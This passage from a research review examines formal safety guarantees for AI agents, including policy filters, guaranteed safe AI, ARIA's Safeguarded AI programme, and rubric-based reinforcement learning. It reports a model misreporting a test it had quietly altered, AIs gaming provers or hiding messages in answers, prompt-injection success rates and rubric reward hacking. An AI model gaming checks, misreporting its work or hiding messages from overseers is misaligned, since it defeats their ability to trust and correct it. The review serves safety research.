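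The largest group, on consent, is harder to classify. The judge found no proper agreement in the dialogue, while the filter had a matching confirmation on record. But these experiments used another model call in place of the trusted confirmation screen, and the audit found cases where that call got the confirmation wrong, including one approval that did not preserve the customer's price limit. The trusted base was at fault in those cases, and the judge was probably at fault in the rest.

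That leaves about 20 calls that may reflect a specification gap, mostly transfers to a human agent, which the Lean rules don't cover. The audit also found missing rules on the total extra data a customer may buy and on collecting all the items before an exchange. The 6.5% is a poor estimate of how often the rules missed something because it includes many false alarms, and because the audit of flagged episodes could not reveal violations that the judge overlooked.

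### Harm outside the rules and work the rules forbid

A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against hostile instructions, placed either in the agent's prompt or in material it reads. Sankar and colleagues ran seven of its fourteen domains with a deliberately simple set of rules, which allowed the agent to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything.

With the filter, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. The success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

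| Domain | Legitimate tasks, no filter | With filter | Direct attacks, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |

(The seventh domain, file handling, has no direct attacks. Success on its legitimate tasks fell from 22.2% to 3.0%.)

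Direct attacks never succeeded in travel, finance and law, but neither did any legitimate task. The paper acknowledges this and treats the zeros as the most protection that a read-only rule set could give. The telecom results are encouraging, because legitimate tasks there rarely require the agent to change anything. Agents solved 1,918 legitimate cases only without the filter. With the filter, 992 of these failed when it refused to register a patient, and another 810 when it refused some other change that nobody had authorised. These failures occurred because the specification was too strict and the filter enforced it correctly. A shop or a hospital would need rules that permit some changes, and nobody has measured how many attacks would succeed under such rules.

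The same rules were also too weak, because they covered only tool calls. An agent can do harm through its reply alone, by misstating a bill or giving a patient a wrong diagnosis. DTap scores some customer-service and travel attacks on the reply alone. These succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the filter and in 30.2% with it. Across all kinds of attack, 289 succeeded despite the filter. The filter had allowed no call that changed anything in any of them, and no call at all in 158. The theorem was true in all 289 cases, but the rules had no way to refer to reply text, just as the model at Thule did not include the moon.

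Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that looks for a small change to a refused call and proves that the rules allow the edited call. On τ²-bench, 252 refusals were due to the values in the call, and the search found a repair for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method instead of another one. The proof shows only that the rules allow the edited call. Whether the call is still what the customer wanted depends on a separate specification of acceptable edits, which someone also has to write. The search ran only after the episodes had ended, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

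### Translating instructions into rules

Most organisations write their instructions for agents in prose. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automates the translation into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for rules about who may do what. A language model proposes Cedar rules based on the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any rule documents. It then revises the rules in response to objections from two critics.

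The "hard" critic is ordinary software that rejects faulty syntax, references to things that don't exist, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic is another language model, which assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the text. Rules that pass the hard critic can still misstate the text, and the pipeline relies on the language model's judgement to catch those errors.

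Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. The benchmark has no safety rules of its own, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written 88 in English, using a language model and a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could cause harm. They turned 23 of the 88 into code by hand, and the pipeline covered more of them automatically. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules, including runs that Hong's 23 coded rules had already made safe by the standard of those rules. The Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 such runs on ordinary tasks.

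This is evidence of wider coverage, but it could equally be evidence of over-strict rules. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. On tasks designed to provoke violations, they blocked 99 of 99. A rule set that refused every change would have scored slightly better. Many of the blocks may be strictly correct under the 88 rules, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. An agent that knew about those rules might have complied and finished the task. The experiment measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work.

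Mondl and colleagues also write that their block rate is "consistently higher" than the rate of unsafe runs under Hong's 23 rules. Their table contradicts this for agents with unrestricted tools, where the block rate was 30.3% and the unsafe rate 39.0% on ordinary tasks, and 72.0% and 78.0% on the provocative ones. They do warn that developers will switch the protection off if they find the rules too narrow. Some of the blocks came from rules that a model had copied from Hong's code because the English text didn't contain them.

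### Defects in translated rules

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) catalogued what goes wrong when a language model translates instructions into rules and software then enforces them without judgement. In τ²-bench, they found that the instruction to authenticate the customer first had become a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get started.

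Checks on the names of tools and their arguments catch this kind of defect without a theorem prover. When Yu and colleagues turned the checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

Other rules run correctly but encode the wrong requirement. The telecom instructions require the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that did the opposite and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

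A subtler mistake survived into the final airline rules. The instructions say that customers cannot modify basic-economy flights but can change cabin. The translated rule blocked both. The team checked the translation against hand-written rules, which also refused all 228 calls that the translated rules would have refused, but the hand-written rules contained the same mistake. The researchers found it only when another model reviewed a sample of refusals against the full instructions and they checked its objections against the recorded facts. At least four of those refusals were wrong. Comparing two versions of a rule is a weak check if both come from the same misreading. Philipp described this problem with code and tests written by a single agent.

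### Why nobody can prove the translation right

It would be better to prove that the formal rules agree with the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, states that such a proof would have to show that the text and the rules lead to the same decision on every action, in every state that the system can reach. The paper argues that this criterion cannot be checked directly. Natural language is ambiguous, so the text has to be interpreted before it can be compared with the rules, and any automated procedure for interpreting it will be right only with some probability. The text also uses words such as "sensitive" or "trusted" without specifying which files or websites they cover, while a formal rule needs a definition.

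In the airline tasks, for example, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes a booking. If it announces three changes and the customer says yes once, the text doesn't settle whether it has complied. Yu and colleagues used the same transcripts to compute an unfiltered agent's violation rate under both readings. It was 66.3% if each change needs its own confirmation and 36.8% if one confirmation covers the whole batch. A formal rule has to adopt one reading, and no proof could show that it is the right one.

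The argument rules out a proof that the rules match the text, but developers can still gather evidence by testing the rules on sample requests or translating them back into English, as Amazon's tools do. The position paper suggests restricting the form of the text and the rules until an automated comparison becomes reliable, and looking for ways to bound the disagreement that remains.

The person who owns the rules, if available, can also settle an ambiguity by deciding what the rule means. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both the code that enforces a rule and the formal conditions that the code must meet, and a verifier then proves that the code meets them. Since the code and the conditions can share a misreading of the rule, the system also lists the ambiguities it finds and asks the user to resolve them. When no user is available, it picks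 the most plausible interpretation of each, and the proof then shows only that the code meets conditions based on a guess.

Another option is to prove short statements about a long set of rules. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) filters the commands of coding agents by running each one in isolation and observing its effects before letting them take hold. Its 24 rules are too intricate to trust on inspection, so Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of them in Lean. One is that data marked secret never reaches the agent, which a reviewer can judge more easily than 24 interacting rules. The properties still depend on somebody having marked the right files, and they can't rule out harm that lies in the meaning of an action, such as bad code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues developed the rules by revising them repeatedly, using a language model to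 propose changes and benchmark runs to find faults.

### When the written instructions are wrong

Even a perfect translation would preserve any mistake in the original text. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give this problem a formal definition. Let $\sigma$ be a state of the system, including its database and the conversation so far, and let $a$ be an action. The written rules define a function $\pi_{\text{spec}}$ that permits or denies $a$ in $\sigma$. A second function, $\pi_{\text{req}}$, gives the decision that the organisation really requires. The gap is the set of cases in which the two differ:

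$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{spec}}, \pi_{\text{req}}) = \{(\sigma, a) \mid \pi_{\text{spec}}(\sigma, a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(\sigma, a)\}.$$

The definition covers both weak and over-strict rules. It is slightly idealised, because an ambiguous text, such as the confirmation clause, doesn't define a single function.

Choi and colleagues use it to separate two kinds of failure. In an execution failure (Type I), the agent breaks the written rules. In an alignment failure (Type II), the agent violates the required rules by following the written ones. A filter such as LEANGUARD can prevent Type I failures that involve tool calls, provided its rules match the written ones. It does not prevent Type II failures, and it can make matters worse by stopping an agent from acting on judgement that is better than its instructions.

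The researchers found three recurring kinds of gap in the τ-bench instructions, all of which made the written rules too strict in their examples:

- The airline's travel insurance pays a refund for cancellations "given health or weather reasons". The agent takes this list as complete, but the airline means it to include other unforeseen events.
- The shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the same product. Nobody wrote down the exception for a customer whose chair arrives broken and who wants the same chair again.
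- The airline offers compensation when a customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel". The intention was to compensate the customer in either case.

They then built 30 test tasks around such gaps. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 66% of the time on the original airline tasks. On the airline tasks with a gap, it succeeded 1% of the time, although the actions themselves were no harder. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 30% of the time on the same tasks. A filter that enforced the written rules exactly would presumably have blocked even those successes.

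PolicyBank, their remedy, keeps notes on what each tool may do. After every task, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's comments and revises the notes. This raised Gemini's success on the airline gap tasks to 74%, compared with 90% when people supplied a precise correction of the rule. When the developer reported only whether the task had passed, success was 31%. Most of the improvement came from a person explaining what the agent should have done.

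The corrections could also go too far. After one comment about the insurance rule, the notes became so permissive that the agent cancelled a flight for an ineligible customer who had just changed plans. A later failure led the second model to distinguish unforeseen reasons for cancelling from voluntary ones.

In these experiments, $\pi_{\text{req}}$ came from the benchmark's answer key. Earlier auditors had noticed that the key contradicted the written instructions in places, and they thought the key should be corrected to match the instructions. Choi and colleagues kept the key and declared the instructions wrong. Either choice is coherent, and since the airline is imaginary, nobody can confirm which policy it intended.

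## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

A filter like LEANGUARD checks whether the rules allow a tool call, but it doesn't predict the call's effects. Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is unlikely to cause harm in the outside world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that this is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a wider family of approaches, which they named "guaranteed safe AI". The paper's seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

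### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

To put this formally, let $\alpha$ be the AI system, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed and done so far. For each state of the world and each action, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the pair $(\alpha, m)$, such as the highest probability of a fatal accident under any of those distributions. The verifier computes a range $V_\psi(\alpha, m)$ for that number, and the system passes if the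 range lies within permitted limits. If society accepts a risk of one in a million, the condition is

$$V_\psi(\alpha, m) \subseteq [0,\ 10^{-6}].$$

The model uses a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known odds. An engineer may know how often a sensor fails but have no basis for saying how likely a stranger is to step into the road. The model can then include both the case where the stranger steps out and the case where they don't, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to cover both.

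Since the proof assumes the world model, the model belongs to the trusted base. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a thousand steps, this bound is only about 37%. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models, and someone has to establish $\varepsilon$ by measurement.

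Tegmark and Omohundro also propose requiring an untrusted AI to supply a proof with every program it writes, and having secure hardware refuse to run any program without a valid one. This could work even if the AI were far more intelligent than the people controlling it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI find the proofs, but they want humans to stay in charge of the specification.

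### What the proponents say about specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches to each component by how much safety an approach would provide if it worked. The scale for world models runs from level 0 to 5, and the scale for specifications has eight levels. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and strong guarantees starting at level 8.

| Level | Specification |
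|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
| 2 | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

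LEANGUARD's rules would be at roughly level 3. The scale doesn't measure whether a particular specification is right, so a comprehensive formal definition of harm with a mistake in it would still be at level 6.

The paper acknowledges how hard the upper levels are. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Learning the specification from human choices doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data of most kinds fits more than one account of what people want.

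Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make specifications easier to write. Developers can specify the whole system instead of its parts, for example by requiring a car to keep its distance from obstacles without defining what a pedestrian looks like. They can choose a rule that is stricter than safety requires. AI can also help by criticising a draft specification or finding cases where two drafts conflict.

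### "This system does not help cause a pandemic"

Suppose a company wants to prove this sentence about its AI system. One kind of specification that Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, mentions is a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Applied here, it would be

$$P(\text{pandemic} \mid \text{system runs}) - P(\text{pandemic} \mid \text{system does nothing}) \le \varepsilon.$$

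The formula is short, but every term in it needs a definition and data.

| Term | What people must decide | What they must measure or model |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | How many cases, in how many countries, over what period | Which pathogens can infect people, and how they would spread |
| System | Whether stolen copies and added tools count | Whether the running machine is the one in the proof |
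| Help | Whether explaining published research counts, or only designing a pathogen | How much each kind of help improves an attacker's chances |
| Cause | What "doing nothing" means for a system already in wide use | What attackers could achieve without it |
| $\varepsilon$ | How much added risk is acceptable, and who decides | How far the errors in the other estimates add up |

Even with all of this in place, a system could satisfy the formula and still help to cause serious harm. The formula counts only the net effect, so a system that prevented two pandemics through vaccine research and helped to cause a third could meet it. The system could also help an attacker freely if another AI would have given the same help, since its own contribution would then be close to zero.

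Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in terms of individual events. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. The simplified form they give handles the vaccine case but not the second attacker. It also requires someone to supply the default and a numerical value for every outcome. They call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

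Proponents respond by proposing to prove something narrower. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests checking whether a virus could enter human cells at all. The verifier would take every protein that the virus encodes and every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. Ammann acknowledges that this rule is too strict, because it would also block some useful gene therapies.

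It may also be weak. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model of bare proteins could miss the cause of several past pandemics. A careful modeller would add the sugars, but only because biologists already know about them. Cholera has also caused pandemics, and a rule about viruses doesn't cover it because it is caused by a bacterium.

Omohundro narrows the claim further in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make any others. This is far more realistic, since it requires a model of the machine and not of the human body. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Their 2023 paper can easily be read as proposing one, because it describes hypothetical design software that releases only designs that are "provably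 safe for humans". With a list, the board decides which sequences are safe, and the proof would not show whether the board was right.

### Disputes over the world model

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes and answers, raises much the same objection to these plans as Fetzer did to program verification. Engineers proved that software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. Dickson expects the same limit to apply to AI, and doubts that anyone can collect enough data about the starting conditions to predict what a system will do to people. In biology, one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell.

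Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions. A model that includes everything that could really happen, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch control to a simpler backup system when they diverge.

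Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, finds it "risible" that anyone could build such models and still prove something useful with them. The difficulty is real, because a model of traffic in which other drivers may do anything physically possible is sound, but no journey is provably safe in it. To prove anything, the modeller has to exclude some behaviour, and then someone has to show that real drivers don't behave that way. Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring tests the model.

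*Formal Verification is Overrated*, an earlier talk by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), distinguished four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each can fail to match the next. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't remove the last mismatch, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

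Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe correctly replies that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include probabilities. But Tegmark (2023) had made the stronger claim in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given soon after his paper with Omohundro, in which he called for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

Ammann makes more modest claims, saying that the approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates retreat to closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. This is a fair criticism of the movement as a whole, though Hatfield-Dodds concedes that the two arguments often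 come from different people. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together make society much harder to attack, even if none of them makes a general-purpose AI safe.

### Proofs written by an adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the fact that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false statement. Dougherty and von Hippel, who work on verified software for AI security, warn that an AI under pressure to produce proofs can instead define a concept so that the theorem becomes trivial, or prove something about a simplified copy of the program. They once asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

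The proof software can also be vulnerable. Dougherty and von Hippel got ACL2, an established theorem prover, to accept that 1 + 1 = 3 by using a setting that tells it to trust outside code. They also counted 83 reported bugs in Agda, a proof language, under a label for proofs of a contradiction, and 74 of these were closed. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Human users rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI that is rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for them.

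The vulnerabilities in the software can be fixed by rechecking every proof with a small independent program that has no such settings. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, says 300 lines of Python are enough. But a small checker doesn't help with a misleading definition, because the proof is then valid. Dougherty and von Hippel therefore see better ways to elicit and validate specifications as a large part of the solution.

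An AI could also do harm through a correct answer. If a task has many valid solutions, the AI can hide a message in its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single solution, so Ammann suggests a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

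### Which objections cheaper proofs answer

Hatfield-Dodds's argument that nobody can reason formally about billions of model weights is mainly about how much work a proof would take. The proponents largely accept it and avoid the problem, either by checking the AI's outputs or by having the AI write ordinary software that is easier to verify. AI has greatly reduced the work the second approach takes. Tegmark reports that the success rate on one set of verification tasks rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and Claude's proofs for 123 libraries came later. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary software can replace neural networks at the tasks they do best.

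Dickson's objections about physics and biology concern the trusted base. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer them, because they arise from a lack of knowledge about the world. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems but argued that modelling and specification would remain the obstacles. Ammann expects AI to help with those too, by drafting models and producing surprising counterexamples for experts to consider. That seems likely, but experts would still need laboratory data to confirm a drafted model of how a virus binds to a cell.

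The remaining objections concern the specification. No theorem can determine whether explaining a published paper counts as helping an attacker, or how much risk is acceptable. This problem may become more pressing as proofs become easier to produce, because people will rely on more specifications, and an AI that can search for proofs can also search for gaps in the specifications.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

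The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. The plan also included demonstrating the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

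In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a single organisation for machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models, and Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

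In a new plan from May 2026, Ammann, who has since become director, says that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions about attackers. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks each system. If that group is also allowed to violate the stated assumptions, its attacks will test the specification as well as the software.

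These goals are much more tractable than proving that an AI won't cause a pandemic, and they are closer to the software proofs of the past two years than to the original gatekeeper. The May plan describes tools still in development and reports no finished proof that an AI system is safe in the physical world.

The plan gives specifications a larger role. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One strand of the programme therefore covers tools that help people state what they want and check the resulting specifications for edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another covers how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

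## Medical answers trained to satisfy rubrics

Developers can train a chatbot to give better medical answers with reinforcement learning, without proving anything about it. The model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. A program can score a mathematics answer by comparing it with a known result, but it can't score advice to a worried parent that way. Developers instead use a rubric for each question and have another language model, the judge, decide whether the answer meets its criteria.

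The rubric is the specification here. Unlike the proved programs and filters, the model changes during training in whatever direction raises its score. If some bad answers score well, training tends to produce more of them.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion $k$ in a rubric has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something an answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if criterion $k$ holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. As Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) define it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

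$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns the weight of every good thing it does and every bad thing it avoids, as a share of the total.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. One answer reads, "Have your baby examined today, even if she seems well. Call your doctor now, or go to the emergency department." A longer one reads, "Fevers are harmless at this age, so call your doctor only if it lasts more than three days. Take the temperature with a digital thermometer under the arm. Offer feeds often. Watch for a rash or trouble breathing." A fever in such a young baby can be the only sign of a serious infection, so the short answer is right, and the long one is dangerous because a parent who follows it could wait three days before calling a doctor.

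| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby examined today | 4 | Yes | No |
| Says whom to contact | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a false medical statement | −2 | No | Yes |
| Names two warning signs | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends frequent feeds | 2 | No | Yes |

$$R_{\text{short}} = \frac{4+2+2}{15} \approx 0.53 \qquad R_{\text{long}} = \frac{2+3+2+2}{15} = 0.60$$

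The long answer wins even though the judge made no mistakes, each criterion is sensible, and the urgent advice has the largest weight. This is a specification gap, because the points for routine advice make up for the missing urgent advice. If the judge also mistook the mention of a doctor for advice to have the baby examined today, the long answer would score 13/15, or 0.87, and there would be a checking error in addition to the specification gap.

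Most of the studies below use a training algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With this rubric, GRPO would teach the model to write like the long answer.

### Gains over a single overall score

Without a rubric, developers can ask the judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI compared this method with using rubrics. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, 35.9% with rubrics that an AI had written from reference answers,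 and 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics.

HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, so it favours models trained on them. But rubric training on science questions also improved results on a multiple-choice science exam, by up to a relative 7%. Rubrics also helped judge models of every size prefer an answer that practitioners had approved to a deliberately altered version. In the most successful variant, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues warned that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

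*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports similar gains for following instructions. Checklists were the only method tested that improved a model on all five benchmarks, although a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) did much better on one of them. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers gave every checklist an extra criterion requiring a direct response without off-topic material.

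Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining rubric rewards with program-checked rewards did better than either alone. People can also read a rubric to examine what it rewards, which is much harder with a reward model.

### Errors by the training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, designed their experiment to separate a judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. One judge supplied the reward during training. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in score had to come from the judging. The panel also compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, both with and without the rubric. If the same judges prefer different answers without the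 rubric, the rubric is the likely cause.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of AI-generated rubrics. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and the strong one 92%.

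Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The table gives the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited were not met by the model's answers, according to the panel. Some of the rise in this share may be noise, because once real improvement slows, a larger share of new credits will come from chance changes in an answer or a judgement. But the weak-judge medical model also got worse on HealthBench, which the team used as an outside test. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the strong-judge model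 reached 31.6%.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They accepted part of a requirement that had several parts, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The strong judge's error rate may be overstated, because some of its disagreements with the panel could be the panel's mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on another set of graded answers, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

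Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular rubric criterion, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. If GPT-5.5 missed some of the relevant content, the true figures are lower. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

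Because detecting these errors with a panel of leading models is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that requires no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. This gap narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric describes without being shown it. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

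### A strong judge and an incomplete rubric

Checking errors were relatively rare in the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
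|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A better judge helped, since overall quality fell roughly twice as much in the medical run with the weak judge. But it could not remove the problem, because these rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%.

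During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers. They met slightly fewer of the "avoid this" criteria, down from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Some of the rubrics would encourage padding even with a perfect judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from RubricHub for a simple question about the age when children typically get a common elbow injury. Some of its 16 criteria require a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the injury, while two others require a short answer.

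The preference for the untrained model is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. No doctor compared the answers. The "rubric-free" judges also had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Those instructions are themselves a specification, and they penalise exactly the faults that the rubrics don't cover. The drop in factual correctness doesn't depend on a preference for short answers, but it also comes from the judges' ratings.

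The reversal was also much smaller on HealthBench. Both kinds of grading produced a winner on 718 HealthBench prompts. In 33% of these, the trained model won under the rubric but the untrained model won with the rubric-free judges, compared with 70% on the RubricHub prompts. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The difference fits the proposed explanation, because HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. But HealthBench also has different questions and rubrics written by physicians, which could account for the smaller reversal.

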